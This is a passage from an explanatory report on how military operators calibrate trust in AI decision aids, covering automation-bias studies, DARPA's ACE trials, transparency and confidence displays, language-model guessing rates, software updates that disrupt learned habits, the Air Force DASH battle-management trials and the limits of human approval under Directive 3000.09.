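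## How operators learn a machine's limits and keep that knowledge current

An operator has to judge from a machine's test figures how reliable it is in the case on the screen, and revise that judgment when the weather, the enemy or the software changes. Operators learn some of the machine's limits through training and practice before a mission, and can learn more from its display during one, but a software update can suddenly make some of this knowledge wrong.

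### General knowledge of AI

Armed forces can start by teaching people about AI in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how such knowledge affects automation bias in a survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds to decide. After most answers, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the team member either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

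The researchers also scored each person's background in AI on practical experience, exposure through news and conversation, and two quiz questions. People with the least background switched in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

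Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias. The advice was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the rest, so a switch could correct a mistake or create one. The results for people who had done badly during practice are more useful. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches made on the AI's advice were corrections. Among those with the most, the share was nearly 70%, which suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad. But few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the results that matter most for training specialists come from a small group.

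The description of the adviser's testing mainly influenced people who already trusted AI and had little effect on those with below-average trust. A briefing on how thoroughly engineers have tested a system may therefore fail to influence the operators who distrust it most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where every student learns about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. The estimates are 8% and 18% when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for other differences. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost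 alike.

This is how well-trained officers should behave, but the comparison cannot show that training was the cause. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. However, their totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so this figure seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to reject.

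### Measuring pilots' trust in flight

Pilots learn how a particular AI system will behave in a steep turn by working with it, not from general knowledge of AI. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, tried to measure this learning. In the arrangement it tested, AI flies the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aimed to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it, because more trust improves calibration only if pilots trust the machine too little.

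An AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in 2020. In December 2022 several AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. In a study of trust, test pilots also flew L-29 jet trainers fitted with sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses.

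In one live-flight experiment of this kind, nine pilots each worked on a mission-management task while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Researchers recorded how often the pilots took back control, how much they looked at what the autonomy was doing, and how hard they were working. These measures matched the pilots' own ratings of trust, so a computer could in principle track a pilot's trust from moment to moment. But judging whether that trust is justified also requires knowing how reliable the machine is in the manoeuvre being flown. A pilot who checks the autonomy every two seconds may be too suspicious or may have noticed something wrong.

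The X-62A later flew against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI. That is good evidence of safety under test conditions, but a pilot who has never seen a system fail has learned little about where it would fail.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres in an aircraft that an autonomous agent appeared to control. With the system, they performed their other tasks better, felt less mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance and lower workload are clearly useful, but the increase in trust is harder to judge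 because the autonomy was simulated, so the experiment could not show how much trust a real agent would deserve.

Pilots now have to build the same knowledge about other aircraft. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives in flight to an uncrewed FQ-44 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to trust between operators and such drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). There has been little chance for exercises so far. Four of the drones left for their first large one only in December, and the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). So most pilots will probably meet the drones first in a simulator.

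In a simulator, instructors can make the machine fail on purpose. In an experiment described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, pilots monitored four simulated drones and chose one for a strike. A drone made errors in four of the six scenarios. But simulated drones fail only in ways their programmers thought of. The differences DARPA found between simulation and flight are worth teaching to pilots because they show where simulator experience could mislead them.

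### When following the machine pays

During a mission, an operator has to decide case by case whether to follow the machine. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a simple rule for this, which comes from the researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada. Let P_auto be the probability that the machine succeeds at a task, P_man the probability that the person would succeed alone, and P_trust the person's estimate of P_auto. The two errors are

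over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot wins 75% of a certain type of engagement and the autonomous system wins 60%. A pilot who thinks the system wins 90% will hand over control and win less often. One who thinks it wins 70% is also wrong, but will correctly keep control. Operators therefore need to know whether the machine is better or worse than a person at the task in hand, but they don't need an exact figure for it. They also need to know their own ability, which few armed forces measure as carefully as they measure software.

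An overall success rate is often not enough to decide when a pilot should follow the machine. Suppose the pilot succeeds 80% of the time in both clear air and cloud, while the machine succeeds 95% of the time in clear air and 65% in cloud. If half of all engagements take place in each condition, the machine also averages 80%, so always following it gives the same result as never following it. A pilot who knows how the machine performs in each condition can follow it only in clear air and raise the success rate to 87.5%.

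### Showing what the machine is doing and why

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should show its operator. Their model, based on the three parts of situation awareness, goes further than the general advice to make a machine's status observable. In the example below, software recommends how to inspect a suspicious boat near a harbour.

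| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goal and proposed action | Send drone 2 and patrol boat 1 |
| 2 | The reasons and the constraints | Drone 2 is nearest; drone 1 is low on fuel |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | Arrival in six minutes, or nine if the wind rises |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three missions in each set of eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.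 A participant who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time.

Participants made better decisions as the display showed more information, and they rated the agent as more trustworthy and easier to use. They took no longer to respond and reported no heavier workload, which is encouraging because extra information usually takes time to read. But the participants had the facts that the agent had missed, so the experiment shows that transparency helps people notice when a plan conflicts with something they know. It is weaker evidence about errors that nobody outside the machine could spot.

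Other tests of the model found some drawbacks. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, found that transparency helped operators perform better and trust the agent more appropriately, again without necessarily adding workload. Trust stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty, which is reasonable when a machine is unsure. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when the interface portrayed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable. An air force that chose displays based on pilots' preferences might therefore reject the more helpful one.

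In other Army experiments, showing operators an agent's reasoning made them less complacent in one case and had little effect in another. But adding details that operators found ambiguous made them more complacent and lowered their performance.

Pilots who direct several drones have little attention to spare. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that past proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. If each drone showed one item at each of the three levels, the pilot would have 9 to 24 items to follow while flying. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that the decisions would have to become "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight. Showing the reasons only on request, or only when something has changed, would reduce the load, but the designer would then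 have to predict which changes matter.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a simpler aid, a continuously updated display of the machine's confidence. They studied icing in flight. Ice on an aircraft's wing or tailplane can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose if the ice is on the wing and pulls back if it is on the tailplane, so a wrong answer is dangerous. A neural-network decision aid helped pilots detect the ice and respond.

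Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its current confidence and the recent trend. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. This may be the most valuable result for command, because staffs often stick to a plan after evidence suggests it is failing.

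The benefit depends on how closely the confidence figure matches the machine's real chance of being right. Taylor describes a dogfight display, projected in the pilot's headset, that showed whether the autonomy judged its position to be offensive, neutral or defensive, warned of violent manoeuvres, and estimated the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and showing it would help only if it was reliable. Taylor concluded that the estimate probably needed to combine the machine's own assessment with that of an independent program.

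The designers also had to slow the display down, because the autonomy reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for any pilot to follow. Taylor notes that a display that calibrates trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the system. A company has little reason to build that feature well unless the buyer insists, since it would expose the weaknesses of the company's own product.

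An air force can test a display of the autonomy's estimated chance of winning by collecting every fight in which it showed 75% and counting how many the autonomy won. The figure is calibrated if the autonomy won about three-quarters of them. To be useful, the estimate must also vary with the autonomy's chances in each fight. A program that shows 80% every time and wins 80% of its fights is perfectly calibrated, but the pilot can't use its display to decide which fights to take over.

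### The edge of a machine's competence

A confidence score is also reliable only if the machine has interpreted its situation correctly. When the machine operates outside the conditions it was built for, the score may be as wrong as the decision. Andrew Hutchins, Mary Cummings and colleagues therefore proposed in 2015 that displays show the limits of a system's competence. Their design treats sensing, planning and acting as separate sources of uncertainty, so an operator could see that a drone's navigation was sound while its camera was close to its limits.

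According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), experts had to set the confidence values in advance for each scenario. Four kinds of weather, five of terrain, three of target and two levels of jamming already make 120 scenarios, and the experts may leave out a dangerous one. The paper's framework has the machine calculate its own confidence from information it already uses to plan. The calculation covers whether the machine has interpreted the task correctly, how good its method of solving the task is, how well its model fits the world, the expected outcome and its past performance.

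*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) tested one of these factors, the expected outcome. Participants recruited online guided a robot through a simple navigation task, either steering it themselves or letting it drive. When they saw beforehand how the robot rated its chances of success, their reliance on it better matched its ability and they got better results, but their stated trust rose only slightly.

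How well a machine's model matches the world is probably the factor that matters most in war, and it is the hardest for the machine to assess. If a route planner's map lacks a newly laid minefield, the planner will calculate a chance of safe arrival that is too high. Engineers can at least flag the limits they know about. A notice that visibility is lower than in any of the test data, or that the map is three weeks old, gives the operator a definite reason to check and requires no theory of machine confidence.

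### Why language models make this harder

A language model answers in sentences rather than with a score, as a radar classifier does, and its description of a bridge it has good information on can read much like its description of one it has invented. People judge a colleague's certainty partly from hesitation and vagueness, but a model's writing may show neither when it is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The problem shrank when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence.

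Models also differ greatly in how often they answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

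These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so the share of all its answers that are wrong also depends on how much it knows. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 300 and declines the rest, it gives 177 wrong answers, or about one in five of all its answers. If the second guesses on only 4%, it gives 12 wrong answers, or about one in 59. Although both models know the same amount, an intelligence officer can use the second with far less checking. An officer who learned to rely on one would be badly prepared for the other, even if both had the same interface.

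The test covers factual questions, so a model's rate could differ when it summarizes intercepted messages. A low rate is also a drawback if a model declines questions on which even an uncertain answer would help. But the range from 4% to 59% shows that good models don't have to guess often.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that training rewards language models for guessing, as do most tests, which give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The same reasoning applies to a decision to fire when a false engagement would be nine times worse than a miss.

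Another approach trains the model to state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues reward a model for a correct answer and subtract a penalty of (q − c)², where q is its stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60%, and about 0.36 if it states 95%. In their experiments, this made stated confidence considerably more accurate without making the answers worse, whereas ordinary training for correct answers damaged calibration.

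Such methods require known correct answers. Engineers can check a model against millions of mathematical or factual answers, but a commander carries out at most one of several proposed courses of action, and only once. If a model estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of success, there may never be enough comparable plans to test that figure. An officer should therefore ask for the facts and assumptions behind the estimate, many of which staff can check, and treat the percentage as an opinion.

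### When an update breaks what people have learned

What operators learn about a machine's limits applies to a particular version of it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate update can make a team perform worse. Participants played an abstract game in which they decided when to accept an AI's recommendation. The game was new to all of them, so they had to learn when the AI tended to fail. When an update removed some errors but introduced others in situations where players had learned to trust the AI, they kept following its recommendations in those situations.

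Suppose software identifies 1,000 vehicles a day in drone video, and analysts have time to check 200 of those identifications. For simplicity, assume their checks are always correct.

| Location | Vehicles | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 600 | 588 | 594 |
| Under trees | 200 | 120 | 190 |
| Beside buildings | 200 | 190 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 898 | 924 |

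With the old version, analysts learned to check every vehicle under trees, which left 22 errors a day, 12 on open ground and 10 beside buildings. The new version makes 26 fewer errors a day before checking. But if analysts keep checking under trees, they miss 6 errors on open ground and 60 beside buildings, and the team's errors triple to 66. The new version helps only if analysts learn that most errors now occur beside buildings and check there instead, which reduces the team's errors to 16.

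Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here the new version gets at least 50 of those 898 cases wrong, so its score is at most 94%. All 50 errors are where nobody checks. Even a high compatibility score can hide where errors occur, just as a single accuracy score can.

Their remedy changes how engineers train the update. Training normally minimizes a measure of error, L. They minimize L + λD, where D counts the new version's errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily to penalize them. A high λ protects what users have learned but may give up some accuracy. On three data sets, the method produced more compatible updates that remained highly accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to the cases each user sees. In one test, this improved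 the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 13% on average, but the results varied widely between users.

In war, unlike in the game, an enemy may have learned the old version's weakness and begun parking launchers under trees. An update that changes where the system makes errors would then hurt the enemy as well as the analysts. Armed forces might prefer such an update to a more compatible one, provided that they retrain their own people first.

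Not every update calls for the same response. The table suggests a minimum for each kind.

| Change | Effect on old habits | Notice or retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in every condition | Safe, but operators check more than necessary | Written notice with the new figures |
| Errors move to new conditions | Operators check the wrong cases | Practice on examples of the new errors before operational use |
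| New cutoff or confidence scale | A familiar score has a new meaning | New instructions on the display and a short drill |
| A different language model behind the same screen | Past experience may no longer apply | New tests for each task, then retraining |

To know which row applies, developers have to run both versions on the same stored cases and list those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the vehicle example, the list would show the problem with buildings. Even the improvements to Maven after the Minab strike could have changed what experienced users needed to check.

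Staff can also watch for unannounced changes. Suppose the analysts check 20 randomly chosen vehicles beside buildings each day. The old version would get about one of them wrong and the new version about six. If the analysts raise an alarm at four or more errors, they have an 89% chance of noticing the change on the first day and less than a 2% chance of a false alarm on any normal day. While the old version is running, using those 20 checks beside buildings instead of under trees raises the team's errors from about 22 to 29 a day, but an unnoticed update would add 44 a day.

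### What an operator needs to know

This research and the earlier findings on data and reliability support a short list for anyone who has to act on a machine's output.

- How old the underlying information is and where it came from. The Minab school was in the target database under an outdated label.
- How often alerts and silences are right in the expected conditions. Du and colleagues found these figures more useful to operators than hit rates.
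- How well the operator does the same task alone. By Okamura and Yamada's rule, handing over a task helps only if the machine is better at it, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did well in practice followed the AI less.
- Which conditions make the machine fail. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had fewer stalls when they could see its confidence change from case to case.
- What the machine has left out. In the test by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's first choice was wrong when it ignored the commander's intent or new intelligence.
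- Whether anyone has tested its stated confidence on this task. Pilots could use Taylor's estimate of winning only if it was reliable, and computing a reliable one proved difficult.
- How often it guesses instead of declining. Artificial Analysis found rates from 4% to 59% among leading language models.
- What has changed since the operator last trained with it. Bansal and colleagues' players did worse after an update that made their AI more accurate.

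## What human approval can check when machines propose options in seconds

An operator who knows a machine's limits still needs time to apply that knowledge. In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software proposed actions, weapons or whole plans, often within seconds, while people doing the same work by hand typically needed 10 to 20 minutes. Air Force leaders said a person would always make the final decision.

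### The DASH trials of 2025

Each DASH lasted two weeks. Programmers from several companies and one military team wrote software, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them targets, tested it and told the programmers what to fix. Each trial covered one of the 52 decisions in an Air Force model of command and control.

In the first trial, in April, the software suggested actions to take on something on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that they decided seven times faster with it. Since the unaided run came first, practice may explain part of the gain.

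DASH 2, in July, focused on choosing the best weapon for an identified target. The choices included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber operations. The software gave battle managers a ranked list, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three.

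For DASH 3 in September, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting aircraft. One problem was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

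| Trial | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Suggest possible actions | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster with the software, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Match a weapon to a target | 16 minutes, three options | About 8 seconds, ten options, not all viable |
| DASH 3 | Build a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

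### What the figures leave open

Official accounts of DASH 2 differ on how good the software's options were. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". General Claude said weeks later that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. Both statements could be true, because people also propose plans that don't work. If half of their plans fail, as in DASH 3, software can match their accuracy and still often be wrong.

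The speed figures don't match either. General Claude's numbers imply that the software was 120 times faster and produced about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many. The two officers may have been measuring different things, but neither explained how they measured.

The 97% in DASH 3 is more impressive, but Henley does not say who judged the plans, what made one viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. A viable plan may also be a poor one. The figure is also the best result among several tools, and picking the best result tends to overstate how well that tool performs. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and 80% of their plans were viable in the long run, the best of the seven would score about 90% by luck alone. Luck could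 not explain the gap between 48% and 97%, but the winning tool might do less well in a second trial.

Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material and an hour to work. The company behind the 97% result had reformatted all the data for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating COAs is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no mistakes.

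The Air Force has also not published an error rate for people and software working together in DASH 3; the 97% and 48% figures are for the software's plans and people's plans separately. An invitation to companies, copied on the tender site BidNet Direct, lists the questions for the trial, including how quickly and accurately the human-machine team made decisions and how many chances to decide it missed. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, had already warned that testing the person and the machine separately is not enough.

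The team could do better or worse than 97%. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that made a good foundation, so people probably improved some of them. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tends to lower performance when the AI is better than the person.

DASH 3 also did not show whether the developers had fixed the weather errors of DASH 2. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, called weather a key focus, but the simulation could not fully include it. Organizers instead announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A closed airfield tests whether a planner can reroute aircraft, but not whether it accounts for cloud blinding an infrared weapon.

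### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, so that one company's software suggested an action, another's chose the weapon and a third's built the plan. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia's team used the software to complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week's practice. Operators served as "expert evaluators" while helping the developers improve the tools, so they knew the software well but were not independent judges of it. Ohlund said afterwards that data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

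Another DASH followed in July, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which is a useful test because a plan can become unlawful or forbidden after the software has produced it. But Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or viability. The Air Force does not appear to have released a technical report on any of these trials, so the public evidence consists of press releases and interviews.

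### Six thousand plans an hour

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, a single reviewer would need 100 hours to read one company's output. If 70% of the solutions were valid, which was one tool's rate in that trial, 1,800 would be invalid, and at 97%, 180 would be.

A commander doesn't need 300 plans for one problem, but checking even ten takes up most of the time the software saves. If someone reads ten options for a minute each, General Claude's figures give a total of just over 10 minutes, compared with 16 minutes by hand. That makes the staff 1.6 times faster, rather than the 120 times faster it would be without review. Reading only the top three options brings the total to just over 3 minutes, about five times faster than by hand. Nearly all of the remaining time is review,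 so a force can go faster only by reading fewer options or spending less time on each.

People can check fewer plans if software ranks them first. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes an AI wargame that would compare plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, then recommend one and explain why. Nobody would look at the plans near the bottom of the list, even if one of them was the best.

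Ranking also favours plans that the software has overrated. Suppose all 300 plans for a problem have a 60% chance of success, and the software's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The top plan will then have an estimated chance of nearly 90%. It ranks first because the software overrated it the most, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. An officer who reads only that plan therefore sees the most inflated estimate of the 300.

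A ranking also contains value judgements. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of success and would probably kill two civilians, while plan B has an 80% chance and would probably kill none. If the software starts with the percentage chance of success and deducts three points for each expected death, A ranks first by 84 to 80. If it deducts six, B ranks first by 80 to 78. A commander who sees only the order of the list may not know that a programmer chose the deduction. Showing plans that differ in kind would help, but *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) lists how best to group simulated results for a decision-maker among its open questions.

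Sampling gives a fairer picture of the software's overall quality. In an hour, a reviewer could read 60 randomly chosen plans out of the 6,000. If 3% of all the plans were bad, the reviewer would have an 84% chance of finding at least one. But even if the sample contained no bad plans, about 5% of all the plans, or 300, could still be bad. A commander can use the sample to decide whether to use the software that day, but the plan the commander picks will probably not be among the 60.

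Software can check every plan, for example by rejecting any that runs out of fuel or sends an infrared weapon into cloud. If 1,800 of 6,000 plans were invalid and such a check caught nine in ten without rejecting any valid ones, 180 of the remaining 4,380 plans, or about 4%, would be invalid. These would be the hardest to spot, because they contain mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. Checks also miss errors in the data they rely on, so one that consulted the US target database would have approved the school in Minab as a target.

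Playing out each plan in a simulation could reveal some problems that fixed rules miss. Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO* that current command systems have no built-in simulation for exploring options during live operations, and describes an Army system under development that would add one. But a simulated enemy is limited by its programming or training data, so a real enemy may act in ways the simulation doesn't show.

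The most radical answer is to approve rules instead of individual cases. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) expects AI to replace Boyd's loop with "Predict-Act", in which software acts as soon as its confidence in a forecast passes a set threshold. Beforehand, commanders would choose the threshold, stress-test the software and install circuit-breakers that stop it automatically.

Approving rules in advance may be the only form of human control available when threats leave only seconds to respond. But nobody then checks the individual case. If each strike had a 95% chance of being correct, a force hitting 340 targets a day, the US rate in Iran, would get about 17 wrong. That assumes the software's confidence is accurate, and White warns that an enemy can deceive predictive tools and that they miss rare events. People had also approved Patriot's criteria for recognizing missiles in advance,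 and the system shot down a British Tornado that met them. A circuit-breaker might stop two sides' programs from escalating a crisis, but it cannot respond to a mistaken strike that nobody has discovered.

Human approval is most useful when the officer tests the assumptions behind a plan and leaves the arithmetic to software. An officer who handles 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each. That is too short to recalculate the fuel or compare 300 plans, which software can do. It may be long enough to ask whether the plan still serves the commander's purpose, whether a source the software didn't use confirms the target, and whether the officer knows something that isn't in the software's data, such as an imminent ceasefire. For a target like the Minab school, though, three minutes would help only if someone had put a recent photograph beside the plan.

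### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on human involvement is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but US officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and that human judgement does not require manual control.

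The directive therefore allows weapons that choose their own targets and does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise enough judgement by deciding when, where and why to launch such a weapon. The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training and controls that people can understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.

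The directive governs weapon systems, so its special reviews probably do not apply to planning software that only recommends strikes to an officer, such as the tools in the DASH trials. Yet these tools may influence more attacks than any single autonomous weapon. The law of armed conflict still applies to the officer who approves the strike.

The policy may be changing. According to Nichols, the rewrite ordered in June 2026 is meant to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". This is different from requiring human judgement, because a weapon that followed a general's order exactly would respect the chain of command even if nobody had time to consider the individual targets. It therefore matters a great deal whether the new version keeps the old phrase about human judgement.

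### When approval amounts to control

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice for a hearing that afternoon, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The notice mentions AI decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, so the hearing had a wider subject than Directive 3000.09.

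The witnesses' point applies to the Air Force's own plans. In SIGNAL Media, Ohlund uses "on the loop" to mean that the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts, prioritizes and sequences them, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". The term usually refers to a power of veto. Finney says in the same article that the human will always be the final decision-maker. Both officers can be right, because a person can make every final decision without seeing the options the computer left out.

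Exercises could test whether officers are in control by including known bad plans and counting how many get approved. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An officer who approves 15 of 20 plans with serious planted errors has little control over what the machine does, despite having authority over it. Counting how often officers reject plans would not show whether they are in control. If 97 of 100 plans are viable, an officer who approves all of them unread is right 97 times, and so is a careful officer who catches all three bad plans but also rejects three good ones.

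The Air Force could cheaply add such a test to future DASH trials. It would need to plant different kinds of error, because an officer who reliably notices a missing tanker aircraft may still miss an outdated target. The results would also show how long a useful review takes, which armed forces need to know before they set a pace for their staffs.

### Whether planning software erodes command judgement

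Even officers who review plans well today may lose that ability if they stop making plans themselves. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) bases this argument on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that a commander needs *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop it by making decisions under uncertainty. If software makes most of those decisions, the next generation of commanders will have less practice to draw on when the software fails.

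Brittain-Hale and Soldaat identify three ways AI does this damage. Officers become used to deferring to the machine. Staffs that use the same models develop the same blind spots. Political choices get hidden in the software, as when a programmer decides how many points to deduct for a civilian death. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. But in the test by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in only about 8% of cases.

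Their long-term claim is harder to test, and the DASH trials were far too short to do so. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. The doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22% when they worked without it afterward. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop. But these doctors had years of experience, and trainee officers would have less skill to fall back on.

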